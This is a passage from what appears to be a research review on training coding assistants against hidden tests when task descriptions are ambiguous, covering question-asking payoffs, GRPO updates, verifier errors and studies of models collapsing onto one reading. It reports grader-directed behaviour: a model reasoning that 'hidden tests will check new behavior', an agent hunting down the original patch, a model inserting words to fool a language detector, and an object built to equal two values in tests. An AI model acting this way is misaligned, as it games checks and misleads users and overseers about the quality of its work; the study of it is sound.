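The derivation assumes that the assistant's choice and the author's are independent, given what the assistant can see. A model that has memorized the reference solution violates this assumption and can score above 0.50.

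It also assumes that the tests separate every pair of readings. Suppose they separate the first reading from the other two, but not those two from each other. A program for the second or third reading then passes whenever the author chose either, and every guess earns 0.50.

The third assumption is that the assistant implements whichever reading it chooses correctly. If it manages this with probability *r_i*, it should choose the reading with the largest *p_i r_i*. With *r* = (0.5, 0.9, 0.9), the three readings earn 0.25, 0.27 and 0.18, so the reward favours an easier reading that fewer authors chose. (The formula also assumes that each program follows one reading and receives a score of 0 or 1. Other grading rules change the payoffs.)

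### When a question pays

Now let the assistant ask one question before it writes the program. The question costs *c* in reward. With probability *a* the answer reveals the selected reading, and otherwise the assistant learns nothing and makes its best guess. Write *m* for the largest *p_i*. If the code is otherwise right, guessing earns *m* and asking earns

*a* + (1 − *a*)*m* − *c*.

Subtracting *m* shows that asking pays when

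*a*(1 − *m*) > *c*.

1 − *m* is the chance that the best guess fails, and *a* is the chance that an answer would turn that failure into a pass. The cases below all use a penalty of 0.05.

| Case | *a* | *m* | Guessing earns | Asking earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open choice, informed user | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Nearly settled choice, informed user | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.947 |
| Open choice, user with no preference | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

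With an informed user, the question stops paying once *m* passes 1 − 0.05/0.9, or about 0.94.

A user with no preference honestly replies that any of the readings will do. That is useful to know in ordinary work, but the tests still accept only one reading, so the assistant takes a penalty for asking and the answer doesn't improve its score. When *a* is 0, no value of *m* makes a penalized question worthwhile. In ColBench, by contrast, the simulated user can look up the reference code, and the reward doesn't penalize questions.

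*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this calculation. The value of a question is the best expected result after the answer, averaged over possible answers, minus the best expected result without the answer. Here that difference is *a*(1 − *m*).

They also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to ask questions about image requests. They removed details from a full description, had a simulated user answer questions from the full version, and rewarded the model for the share of missing details it recovered. Some simulated users ran out of patience, which limited the number of questions. In a study with 76 people, the trained assistant helped participants match reference images significantly better than the untrained one, with significantly fewer questions. So a reward based on results can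 teach a model to ask useful questions. But every question in that training was about missing information that had a definite answer, because they had removed it from a full description.

The condition for asking assumes, among other things, that an answer never points to the wrong reading. A user who wants decimals to count in MBPP/294 would give an answer that does. If this happens with probability *w*, asking is worthwhile only when *a*(1 − *m*) − *wm* > *c*. With *a* = 0.9, *w* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.9, the left side is zero, so asking isn't worthwhile however small *c* is.

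Asking also helps less when the assistant writes buggy code. If it writes correct code with probability *r* for any reading, the condition becomes *ra*(1 − *m*) > *c*. In the first row of the table, a model with *r* below about 0.11 would lose by asking, because its code would usually fail even after a helpful answer.

The assistant also needs a rough estimate of *m*. If all its samples follow one reading, it may miss the ambiguity and never ask.

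### What eight attempts teach

Whether training reaches the best strategy depends on how it turns scores into updates. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples several attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. If attempt *i* scores *r_i*, its advantage is

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

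Suppose a model makes eight attempts at MBPP/294 and the hidden tests accept only the integer reading. Two attempts follow that reading, three follow the number reading, and three contain bugs. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The two passing programs each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six each get about −0.58, whether they follow the number reading or contain a bug.

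If all eight attempts follow the number reading, they all score 0. Every score then equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the task produces no update. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) gives the probability that all eight attempts receive the same score as *q*⁸ + (1 − *q*)⁸, if each passes independently with probability *q*. That is 43% at *q* = 0.1, 66% at *q* = 0.05 and 92% at *q* = 0.01.

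A model that implements the number reading on every trial, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Richter and Papadakis's experiment, would therefore learn nothing from this task. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a mathematical model of GRPO, where a kind of solution that starts at zero probability stays there.

Mehta and colleagues used a partial-credit reward, the fraction of requested checks that a program passes, so that training could rank attempts that all fail. This helps when eight programs are unfinished in different ways, but it can't help when they all behave alike, because they then pass the same fraction of checks.

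Over many similar tasks, these updates still tend to produce the best guess. Suppose a task has two readings and a group includes attempts at both. The update moves the model towards the reading the task's author chose, and for a given group the move is the same size whichever reading that is. If 60% of authors choose the first reading, the model moves towards it more often than away from it, until nearly every attempt follows it.

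Three or more readings complicate this slightly because GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage. A single pass among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65. With *p* = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and very large groups, the average update becomes zero at *q* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), where the expected reward is 0.38 instead of the maximum 0.40.

The same feature can cause a more serious problem when questions have a price. Return to the first row of the table, where asking raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.90. Suppose seven attempts make the same guess without asking, while the eighth asks, and the code contains no bugs. There are three possible outcomes:

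- The guess is right (50% of tasks). The seven guessers score 1 and the one that asked scores 0.95. The gap is tiny, but so is the standard deviation, and asking gets −2.65.
- The guess is wrong and the answer helps (45%). The guessers score 0, the one that asked scores 0.95, and asking gets +2.65.
- The guess is wrong and the answer doesn't help (5%). The scores are 0 and −0.05, and asking gets −2.65.

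Asking has a positive advantage in 45% of cases and an equally large negative one in 55%, so the average update discourages it, even though asking nearly doubles the expected reward. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a loss of 0.05 count as much as a gain of 0.95. Without that division, the advantages would be about +0.83 and −0.04, and training would encourage asking. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, that a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

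Removing the penalty for asking questions also avoids the problem, because all eight attempts then score the same when the guess is right. Ordinary bugs would reduce the problem by making the guessers' scores vary more. These conclusions follow from the formula, and only a training run could show how much the problem matters in practice.

### A remembered answer, a habit or a policy

A model can raise its training score on ambiguous tasks by learning the answer to one repeated task, the habits of the people who write the tests, or a general policy of asking for clarification. These three differ greatly in how well they carry over to new tasks, but the training curve doesn't distinguish them.

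The first is memorisation. MBPP/294 has the same hidden tests every time it comes up, and they reward the integer check. Once a model remembers this, *m* is 1 and asking gains nothing, so repeating ambiguous tasks removes the reason to ask about them. Training schedules vary a lot in how often they repeat tasks. Mehta and colleagues went through their tasks once, with eight attempts at each. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) went through a set of mathematics questions 12 times with eight attempts each time, or 96 attempts per question.

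The probabilities *p_i* reflect authors' habits. For example, most authors in a collection might filter lists by the types that appear in their own examples. A model that learns this habit will guess better on new tasks by the same authors but may do worse on tasks by others. If a new group of authors chooses the three readings with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), an assistant that always picks the first reading falls from 0.50 to 0.20, which is worse than picking at random.

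*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* shows that a model can learn a verifier's biases without memorising any answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems, each seen only once, with a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B, from another model family, learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. A preference among programmers would be subtler than a ban on English, but the reward would train the model in the same way.

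A policy of asking could carry over to new authors, as long as users can answer the questions with little time and effort. Training would have to include tasks on which *m* stays low even after the model has learned the authors' habits. There is some evidence that reward can teach such a policy for software tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter module trained to ask about incomplete requests matched OpenAI's GPT-5, at 88% of the performance possible with a full specification, while asking 41% fewer questions.

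Changing the tasks or their tests would show which of the three a model has learned. New tasks by the same authors would expose memorisation, and new tasks by authors with different habits would expose a learned habit. A model that asks should still do well on the latter if its user knows which reading the tests check. One could also keep a training task but switch its tests to another valid reading, which would fail a model that remembers the old answer.

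Mehta and colleagues trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code for one pass over 1,700 tasks with hidden checks. It improved on all six outside benchmarks, for example from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. No training task overlapped with a benchmark task, so memorization doesn't explain the gains. But the training tasks stated edge cases, exact interfaces and output formats, which left the model little to guess. The result is good evidence that training on hidden tests can improve engineering, but it provides almost no evidence about how models handle ambiguity.

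### Training with verifiers that reject correct answers

A verifier produces a false negative when it rejects a correct answer and a false positive when it accepts a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi define both relative to the reward the designer intends, so rejecting the number interpretation is a false negative if the designer would accept any valid interpretation. If the designer wanted only integers, the verifier made no error.

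Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured what such errors do to training.

| Experiment | Error in the training reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Random rejection of 70% of correct Python programs | 16.0% of problems solved, against 20.8% with clean rewards |
| Xu and colleagues | Rejection of correct mathematics answers in an unexpected form | Score of 51.82, against 54.46 after repair |
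| Egashira and colleagues | Rejection of correct arithmetic answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on programming tasks with unit tests, using eight attempts per task. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training, and clean rewards raised that by 8 points. When 70% of its correct programs were rejected, it still gained 3.2 points. Accepting 70% of wrong programs did more damage and left it at 14.6%. According to the mathematical model, random errors of this size only slow learning, but the runs lasted two passes over the data, which was too short to confirm that the gap would close.

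Xu and colleagues studied a real verifier's errors. Of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct, mostly with differences in language, formatting or notation. Early in training, the checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the questions. When two language models regraded the attempts, the figure fell to 35%. The 15% of questions that made up the difference should have produced an update but didn't. The scores that Gupta and Joshi report, shown in the table, suggest that such errors do modest but real harm.

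Results from training with random test errors may not carry over to ambiguous tasks, because random errors are a poor model for them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) inverted all test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts at MBPP exercises. Qwen3 8B stayed within one percentage point of clean training at error rates up to 20%, though the uncertainty is wider than that, and a loss of almost three points is possible at 20%. They drew new errors each time an exercise came up, and they say that this does not model persistent blind spots.

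A hidden suite that accepts only one reading of an ambiguous task rejects the other valid readings every time, so the error doesn't average out over repeated attempts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes the same point about the opposite error, where weak tests accept the same wrong program on every attempt.

The experiments by Egashira and colleagues are the closest match because the errors in them were persistent. Even the ban on English mainly delayed learning. But the models could recover because one workaround succeeded on every problem. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejected every answer from some domain, training there could at best plateau.

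Ambiguous tasks could resemble either case. If authors share a habit, a model can adopt it after a delay, as it adopted Chinese. If what the assistant sees doesn't predict their choices, no workaround succeeds everywhere, and guessing can't average more than *m*. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require tasks whose valid readings are known.

The proposed corrections also need such knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate how often a verifier rejects correct answers and adjust the updates accordingly. They estimate this by sending a sample of rejected answers to a second verifier. For an ambiguous task, the second verifier would have to recognise a valid reading that the task's author didn't choose.

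None of these experiments deliberately used tasks with several valid readings, and neither did any training study that Gupta and Joshi describe in their survey of 58 studies. The evidence is also narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Some researchers have probably trained on ambiguous tasks by accident. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares small models trained on MBPP's original tests with models trained on the generated tests of MBPP+, the kind that very likely reject the number reading of MBPP/294. Gupta and Joshi also cite work by Zhang in which 15.3% of a base model's programs passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. On inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong, so the extended tests seem to reject many acceptable programs. But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*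 also uses the generated tests to score the finished models, so a model that had learned to avoid a valid reading would look better on that measure.

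## Choosing one reading without saying so

An assistant scores highest on a hidden test suite by always picking the most likely reading, so training on one should teach a model to stick to a single reading. Several studies have looked for this tendency in finished models. They measured what the models do, not how developers trained them, so they can't establish what causes the tendency.

### Ten programs, one behaviour

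Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini (a cheaper OpenAI model) and Qwen3-32B. They used the exercises in MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and 182 harder problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Each task had an original description and at least one version that researchers had deliberately made worse in earlier work. MBPP+ had three of these: an ambiguous one, an incomplete one that omits a requirement, and one with contradictory requirements.

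For each description, they sampled up to ten programs from a model, one at a time, and ran them on the inputs from the benchmark's tests. They grouped programs that gave identical results on every input. They stopped sampling as soon as a second group appeared, because the model had shown more than one behaviour. If all ten programs were in one group, the task counted as collapsed. These are the shares of collapsed tasks.

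| Descriptions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 59.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 66.1% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 64.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| HumanEval+, underspecified | 86.6% | 76.2% | 89.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 50.0% | 53.3% | 44.5% |

Collapse doesn't lower the score if the single behaviour passes the benchmark's tests. Richter and Papadakis call it detrimental if the behaviour fails them. On the degraded MBPP+ descriptions, 23% to 55% of all tasks showed detrimental collapse, depending on the model and the version, compared with roughly 10% on the original descriptions. Someone who saw only the ten programs could not tell the harmless cases from the detrimental ones.

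The models' programs varied more when the descriptions got worse. The chance that two programs for the same task differ on a random input rose by a factor of 2.79 on average, but half the tasks showed no variation at all.

Sampling more programs helped only a little. On the ambiguous MBPP+ exercises, a single program from Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 44.0% of the time, and at least one of 25 programs passed on 52.1% of the exercises. With the original descriptions, a single program passed 79.7% of the time.

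Ten samples is not many, though, and some of the collapsed tasks would have shown a second behaviour eventually. If *k* samples all agree, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that the next one differs is at most ε, where

*k* = log δ / log(1 − ε), rounded up.

If ten programs all behave identically, another behaviour could still occur up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. With 25 programs, that limit drops to 11%, and the collapsed share of the MBPP+ tasks fell to between 24% and 62%. Getting the limit below 1% takes about 300 programs per task, which Richter and Papadakis say would cost 391 dollars for one pass of Claude Sonnet 4.5 over the 378 exercises.

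### What "wrong" means in these figures

A detrimental collapse is a consistent failure on the benchmark's tests. The number reading of MBPP/294 counts as one, although it returns the largest value in the list. So the 23% to 55% includes both programs that follow another valid reading and programs that are wrong, and the test results can't distinguish them. On LiveCodeBench, most of the failures are probably ordinary mistakes, because GPT-4.1-mini fails more than 70% of those problems on the first attempt even with the original descriptions, and making the descriptions worse did not raise the rate of detrimental collapse.

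The three MBPP+ versions also correspond to different defects. An incomplete description has missing information, and a contradictory one asks for things that no program can deliver together. Only the ambiguous version comes close to genuine ambiguity, and it is artificial: somebody took a clear exercise and blurred it. Experts validated the rewrites, but Richter and Papadakis acknowledge that real descriptions may be unclear in other ways. (Their published pass rates for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on the incomplete version are also identical at every sample size. That looks like a copying error, so I would not lean on those particular figures.)

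The experiment also doesn't show whether the models stated their choice, because it compares only what programs do when they run. A program with the comment "decimals count as values" at the top would be put in the same group as the same program without it. Richter and Papadakis add that they can't tell whether a model failed to represent the other readings or considered them and left them out of its answer.

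### Asking only when the programs disagree

ClarifyGPT treats any variation between sampled programs as a sign of ambiguity and asks a question when it finds some. Richter and Papadakis simulated such conversations with GPT-4.1-mini. The model writes up to ten programs. If they fall into more than one group, it asks a question about the difference, and a second language model, which has access to the intended program, answers. The method adds the answer to the description, and the model starts again. Once all the programs fall into one group, the method returns one of them.

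| Descriptions | Pass rate without questions | Pass rate after the conversation | Pass rate with original description | Wrong program, no question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 23.0% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 32.3% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval+, underspecified | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 11.0% |
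| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 31.9% |

On the ambiguous exercises, the first question alone raised the pass rate from 36.4% to 46.8%. But the method builds each question from an input on which two groups of programs disagree, and a collapsed task, where all the programs agree, has no such input. If GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten programs for MBPP/294 that all counted decimals, the method would find one group, treat the description as clear, and return the number reading. The simulated user could have settled the matter in a sentence, but neither it nor a real user would be asked.

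Disagreement among the programs can also lead the model to ask the wrong question. Suppose all ten programs count decimals, but five return nothing for an empty list and five stop with an error. The model asks about the empty list, the user answers, the ten programs now agree, and the method again returns the number reading. Richter and Papadakis offer this as part of the reason so many tasks fail even after the model asks a question.

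How many do can be worked out roughly. GPT-4.1-mini collapsed on 50.3% of the ambiguous exercises, and 23.0% of all exercises were both collapsed and wrong, so 27.3% passed with no question. The final pass rate of 51.3% then leaves 24.0% for the exercises where the model did ask, which were 49.7% of the total. So even with a user who knew the answer, asking ended in a pass less than half the time. (This assumes that both sets of figures describe the same samples.)

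### Orchid: variation and recognition

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) take a more hopeful view of variation, advising developers to generate several programs and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Their evidence comes from Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 Python tasks taken from HumanEval+ and the larger BigCodeBench. A language model rewrote every description four times, each time adding a different kind of ambiguity: a word with two meanings (lexical), a sentence with two structures (syntactic), a phrase with two meanings (semantic), or an omitted detail (vagueness). People then checked 1,312 of the 5,216 rewrites individually, requiring each to have at least two plausible interpretations that lead to different behaviour.

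One semantic rewrite describes a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. For [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], that could mean [1, 3, 5], with every repeated number removed, or [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], with one copy of each kept. Both readings are defensible, but the original exercise requires the first. The example for vagueness specifies "the product of the digits", while the original exercise multiplies only the odd ones. Nobody could infer that restriction from the sentence, so the problem there is missing information rather than a choice between readings.

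Six models, released between March 2023 and January 2025, wrote five programs for each description. The chance that a single program passes fell by an average of 7.22 percentage points on the ambiguous rewrites. Much of that drop comes from GPT-4, which lost about 8 points on HumanEval but around 29 on BigCodeBench. Its BigCodeBench loss was about the same for every kind of ambiguity, so it may have some cause other than ambiguity. Without GPT-4's BigCodeBench results, the average drop is about 4.4 points.

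Yang and colleagues measure variation by a conflict rate, the share of program pairs in which one program passes a test that the other fails. On the HumanEval tasks, ambiguous descriptions raised the rate from 14.1% to 28.3% for GPT-4 and from 6.8% to 17.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Different models disagreed more often than repeated runs of one model did. On the hand-checked BigCodeBench set, pairs drawn from several models conflicted on 57.3% of the tasks with ambiguous descriptions and 51.0% with clear ones. The measure misses some variation because it counts two programs as agreeing when they give different wrong answers to the same test.

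This is compatible with the collapse study. A conflict rate of 28.3% means that nearly three quarters of GPT-4's pairs passed and failed the same tests. Disagreement is a reason to look at the description again, as Yang and colleagues say, but the description may still be unreliable when a pair agrees.

Instead of examining programs, Yang and colleagues asked the model whether the description was ambiguous and sorted the replies into four levels. From lowest to highest, these are unaware (the reply misses the ambiguity), detection (it recognizes the ambiguity but doesn't locate it), localization (it identifies the ambiguous words) and tackling (it offers plausible interpretations or options for clarifying the wording). For semantic ambiguity in the HumanEval tasks, 32.3% of GPT-4's replies were unaware, 15.9% detection, 21.3% localization and 30.5% tackling.

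| Model | Ambiguous descriptions called ambiguous | Clear descriptions called ambiguous | Ambiguous descriptions tackled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.7% | about 64% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 96.9% | about 94% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | about 63% | 39.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 85.4% | about 82% | 37.8% |
| CodeLlama | 29.9% | about 29% | 5.5% |

Yang and colleagues report precision close to 50% throughout, meaning that only about half of the descriptions flagged as ambiguous were in fact ambiguous. The third column follows from that figure if each comparison had as many clear descriptions as ambiguous ones, which the pairing of tasks suggests. The models flagged clear descriptions almost as often as ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 caught nearly all the ambiguous descriptions only because it flagged nearly every description it was given.

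This result has two limitations. Some of the "clear" originals may themselves be ambiguous, as HumanEval/154 is when the tests include an empty word. The models are also old, and a current one might well do better. Still, we can't learn much from a model's high detection rate when it is asked directly about ambiguity unless we also know how often it calls a clear task ambiguous.

### Agreement without a specification

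When ten programs agree, the models may simply share a default that the description doesn't specify. Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, tested this on a large practical job, translating code for Oracle databases to run on PostgreSQL, a different database system. A fixed panel of language models translated the same 75 pieces of code with and without an 18-document specification of how to do it, and the researchers counted how often the models made the same decisions.

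Three models agreed on 83.1% of decisions without the specification and 83.8% with it. With a panel of two, agreement fell from 83.2% to 79.7%. Neither change means much, since repeating the experiment on a smaller sample moved such differences by a median of 14.4 percentage points. The models did use the specification, since the share of translations that loaded without an error rose from 72.0% to 97.3% with the panel of two. But they didn't need it to agree; on error codes, for example, they agreed every time in both conditions.

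Grynets and colleagues define a decision as determined if every implementation that obeys the specification must make it the same way. An ambiguous task leaves at least one decision undetermined. Their result shows that agreement between models is poor evidence that the specification determined a decision, because the models might have agreed anyway. A researcher without a baseline for how often that happens would have credited the specification with 83.8%.

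Agreement between the models did not guarantee correct results either. When the researchers compared the translated code with a live Oracle database, 19 of 42 checks matched with the specification, and 19 matched without it. In one revision of the documents, the models agreed more often because both ignored the same rule.

Models can keep to their defaults even when told to do something else. One rule told the models how to declare text parameters. Without the rule, 19% of these parameters already followed it. That rose to 23% when the rule was in a paragraph at the end of a document, and to 42% when it was in the document's main table. One of the two models stayed between 3% and 6% wherever the rule was placed. The researchers also tried telling the models to stop and flag undecided points instead of guessing. The precision of their flags went from 0.352 to 0.350 for one model and did not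 change for the other.

These results come from one specification for an invented scenario, and the study was not about ambiguous exercises, but it does show that shared defaults can produce agreement on their own. Where the specification listed several options instead of choosing one, agreement fell from 89% to 52%. A task description that names its possible readings might therefore draw out more variety than one that leaves them unmentioned, though this is a guess based on a single rule.

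### Remembering the answer

A default gives the most common choice. A model that has seen the original project may do better, because it can remember the choice its developers made. In django-14725, the task is to add an option that lets people edit existing records through a web form without creating new ones. An engineer could call this option almost anything, but the tests require the name `edit_only`.

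OpenAI published the reasoning that GPT-5.2 generated for this task. It starts from the model's memory of Django's release notes, then places the code in the development of version 4.1, possibly before the parameter existed. The model then decides to add the parameter, and its reasoning ends with the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

A model that remembers the author's choice can pass whether that choice is common or eccentric, so the limit on how well a model can score by guessing doesn't apply to it. Its score is then weak evidence of how it would handle a choice it had never seen.

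OpenAI looked for similar memories by having GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified tasks over as many as 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some original solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, gave the exact change to a username rule when shown only the task's identifier. This shows that the information is in the model, but not that the model uses it whenever it solves the task. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) grades such memories by how specific they are, from file names to the logic of the repair to the content of the patch or its tests. The most specific grade matters most here, because a model could know to write `edit_only` from one remembered line of the tests but not from remembering which file to change.

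*SWE Atlas* (2026) provides some evidence against memorization. Experts deliberately left the benchmark's descriptions underspecified, and agents that passed did not reproduce the original patch word for word. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a model can still remember one name from the patch while writing the code itself.

Recall is also harder to prevent than looking things up. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reasoned that the hidden test probably came from the project's original change, and went to find that change. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of SWE-bench Pro, blocks this kind of search but acknowledges that its protocol does nothing about what a model memorized in training.

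### A convention or a guess about the grader

Any assistant that fills a gap without asking has to rely on some expectation. It might count decimals in MBPP/294 because most people who ask for a maximum would want 7.5, which I would call a sensible convention. If it skips decimals because people who write such exercises tend to write integer checks, its expectation is about the grader instead. That choice may score higher, but it gives the user no reason to prefer the program.

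The `edit_only` case is less clear-cut. Using the name that Django later adopted helps anyone who plans to upgrade, since their code will keep working. The model could therefore have drawn on its memory of that name to help the user or to pass the tests. In the published reasoning, it mentions the tests but not upgrading, which suggests it was trying to pass them, although a few lines of generated text are weak evidence about what produced the choice.

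Explaining the choice of reading doesn't affect the score, but it can help the user. A sentence such as "I counted decimals, so tell me if you only want integers" lets the user correct a wrong guess. If the assistant's reason is "The tests probably expect this," sharing it doesn't help someone who wants a working function.

An experiment could separate the two more reliably. A researcher could give a model the same task twice, once with the usual mention of hidden tests and once saying that there are no tests and a colleague will review the code. A choice based on the user's likely wishes should stay the same. To check for recall, the researcher could move the task into an invented project with equivalent code but different names. If the model still wrote `edit_only`, the name would be either the model's own habit or a natural fit for the feature. If the model chose another name, it had probably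 been relying on its memory of Django.

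## Writing one program for several readings

An assistant that can't tell which reading the tests accept might try to serve more than one of them. On a task like MBPP/294, it could hedge in four ways:

- It could add an option with a default, such as a flag that switches between all numbers and integers only.
- It could write code that accepts several names or input forms, so that different callers can all use it.
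- It could make several separate submissions, each following a different reading.
- It could follow one reading and state that assumption, so that the user can correct it.

Whether a hedge can raise the score depends on whether the readings require different results for the same call.

### Why an option is still a guess

Suppose the function has the name `largest`, and the assistant writes this:

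```python
def largest(items, integers_only=False):
    kinds = int if integers_only else (int, float)
    return max(x for x in items if isinstance(x, kinds))
```

A user can get either behaviour from this program by setting the flag, but the hidden tests call `largest([3, 7.5, 'b'])` without it, because whoever wrote them didn't know the flag would exist. Python then uses the default, and the program returns 7.5. If the tests expect 3, the program fails just as it would have without the flag. With `True` as the default, it would return 3 and fail a suite written for the number reading.

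Let *x* be a distinguishing input for two readings, so that *P*₁(*x*) ≠ *P*₂(*x*). A deterministic program *Q* that receives only *x* returns a single result, which can't equal both *P*₁(*x*) and *P*₂(*x*), so *Q* satisfies at most one of the readings. Adding an option doesn't remove this limit. The program becomes *Q*(*x*, *z*) with a default value *z*₀, and a test that supplies only *x* runs *Q*(*x*, *z*₀), so the programmer still has to guess a reading when choosing *z*₀. A settings file has the same problem because it also needs an initial value.

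Randomness doesn't help either. If the program flips a fair coin on every call and the suite contains three distinguishing inputs, it passes all three one time in eight. (Python does let a program return an object that claims to equal both 3 and 7.5. That would fool a simple test, but it satisfies neither reading.)

So the expected reward for a program with an option is the probability of its default reading, which is at most *m*, the probability of the best guess. It may be slightly lower, because the additional code could contain a bug. Unless the description asks for an option or the tests use one, a terminal reward gives the assistant no reason to write it.

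### Names and formats

Some readings don't conflict. A reading defines results for certain calls and leaves others undefined, so one program can satisfy two readings if and only if they agree on every call that both define.

Suppose a description uses the names `largest` and `maximum` for the same function. One reader would define `largest`, and another would define `maximum`. Adding the line `maximum = largest` after defining `largest` makes both names work, so a test suite can use either one. Similarly, if the description doesn't say whether a function receives a date as text or as a date object, the function can check which it has received and convert it if needed.

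This works only when the forms are distinct. The text "03/04/2026" means 3 April to some readers and 4 March to others, so the two readings require different results for the same call, and choosing between them is again a guess. Accepting both forms can also fail if a test requires an error for the form that the author didn't support.

The assistant still can't work out function names that the task never mentions, as in the pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation`. Aliases cover only the names that the assistant thinks of, and the name is rarely the only thing that has to match. Suppose there are ten plausible names, five files where the function could live and two orders for its arguments, all equally likely. Ten aliases in one file with one order of arguments would then cover only 10 of the 100 combinations. A Python module can also be written to supply a function for any name, which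 would avoid the import error. But the function would still have to take the right arguments and return the right result, and a reviewer would reasonably question why the code was there.

### Several submissions

If the grader accepts more than one program, the assistant can submit separate programs for conflicting readings. With *p* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), correct programs for the first two readings cover 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of the probability, and a correct program for the third covers the rest.

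Researchers often report a related measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. In the definition used by *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the model samples the *k* attempts independently, so two of them may well follow the same reading. If each attempt follows reading *i* with probability *q_i* and the code has no bugs, then

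pass@k = Σ *p_i* (1 − (1 − *q_i*)^*k*).

For two attempts, the example gives these values.

| How the model makes two attempts | *q* | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first reading | (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Independently, in the authors' proportions | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.60 |
| Independently, in the best proportions | (0.613, 0.355, 0.032) | 0.61 |
| The first two readings, one each | n/a | 0.80 |

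A model that always chooses the first reading gains nothing from a second attempt. Sampling readings independently helps somewhat, but even the best proportions leave the model far below 0.8 because both attempts often use the same reading.

This measure can also serve as a training reward. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) defines a reward of 1 for a whole group of attempts if any of them is correct, on the grounds that people usually prompt a model several times and look for a good answer. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that rewarding the best attempt in a group, instead of the average one, keeps the model's outputs varied. It follows from the formula that such a reward would favour the mixture in the third row over collapse on an ambiguous task, but nobody seems to have tried this.

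Ordinary training improves a model's success with one attempt much more than its success with many. In the *Gibbs-Gap* experiments, GRPO raised a small Qwen model's success rate on mathematics questions from 19.24% to 42.55% with one attempt, but only from 62.68% to 69.39% with 32. This fits the idea that training narrows what a model tries, although the 32-attempt score also started with less room to improve. The result comes from a single training run, and the measure counts variety only where it leads to a correct answer.

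*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) comes closer to the problem in theory. Its learner isn't told which of several standards of correctness applies, so it chooses *k* answers in turn, aiming each at standards the earlier answers fail to meet. In the example, it would pick the first reading and then the second, reaching 0.8.

All of this assumes that something can pick out the program that works. The tests do this during grading, but a user who receives three programs has to choose alone. The choice is easier if the assistant also shows what each program returns for [3, 7.5, 'b'].

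### Does training on hidden tests produce hedges?

Many programmers complain that assistants write too many options, fallbacks and checks, and some blame reinforcement learning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in October 2025 that whatever laboratories do to models in this training leaves them "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors that stop a program. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, published the same month, Teo, Jha and colleagues at Cognition wrote that rewarding models only for passing tests leads to verbose code with too many try-catch blocks, which intercept such errors. Cognition added grading rubrics for code quality to its own training, but the announcement gives no figures for how much this helped or how common the blocks were before.

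*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a forum post, gives the example of a function that reads a number from a database and, if the query fails, logs a warning and returns 0. The post suggests that training encourages this by penalising crashes and failed tests, since a program can pass by continuing with a made-up 0 instead of stopping.

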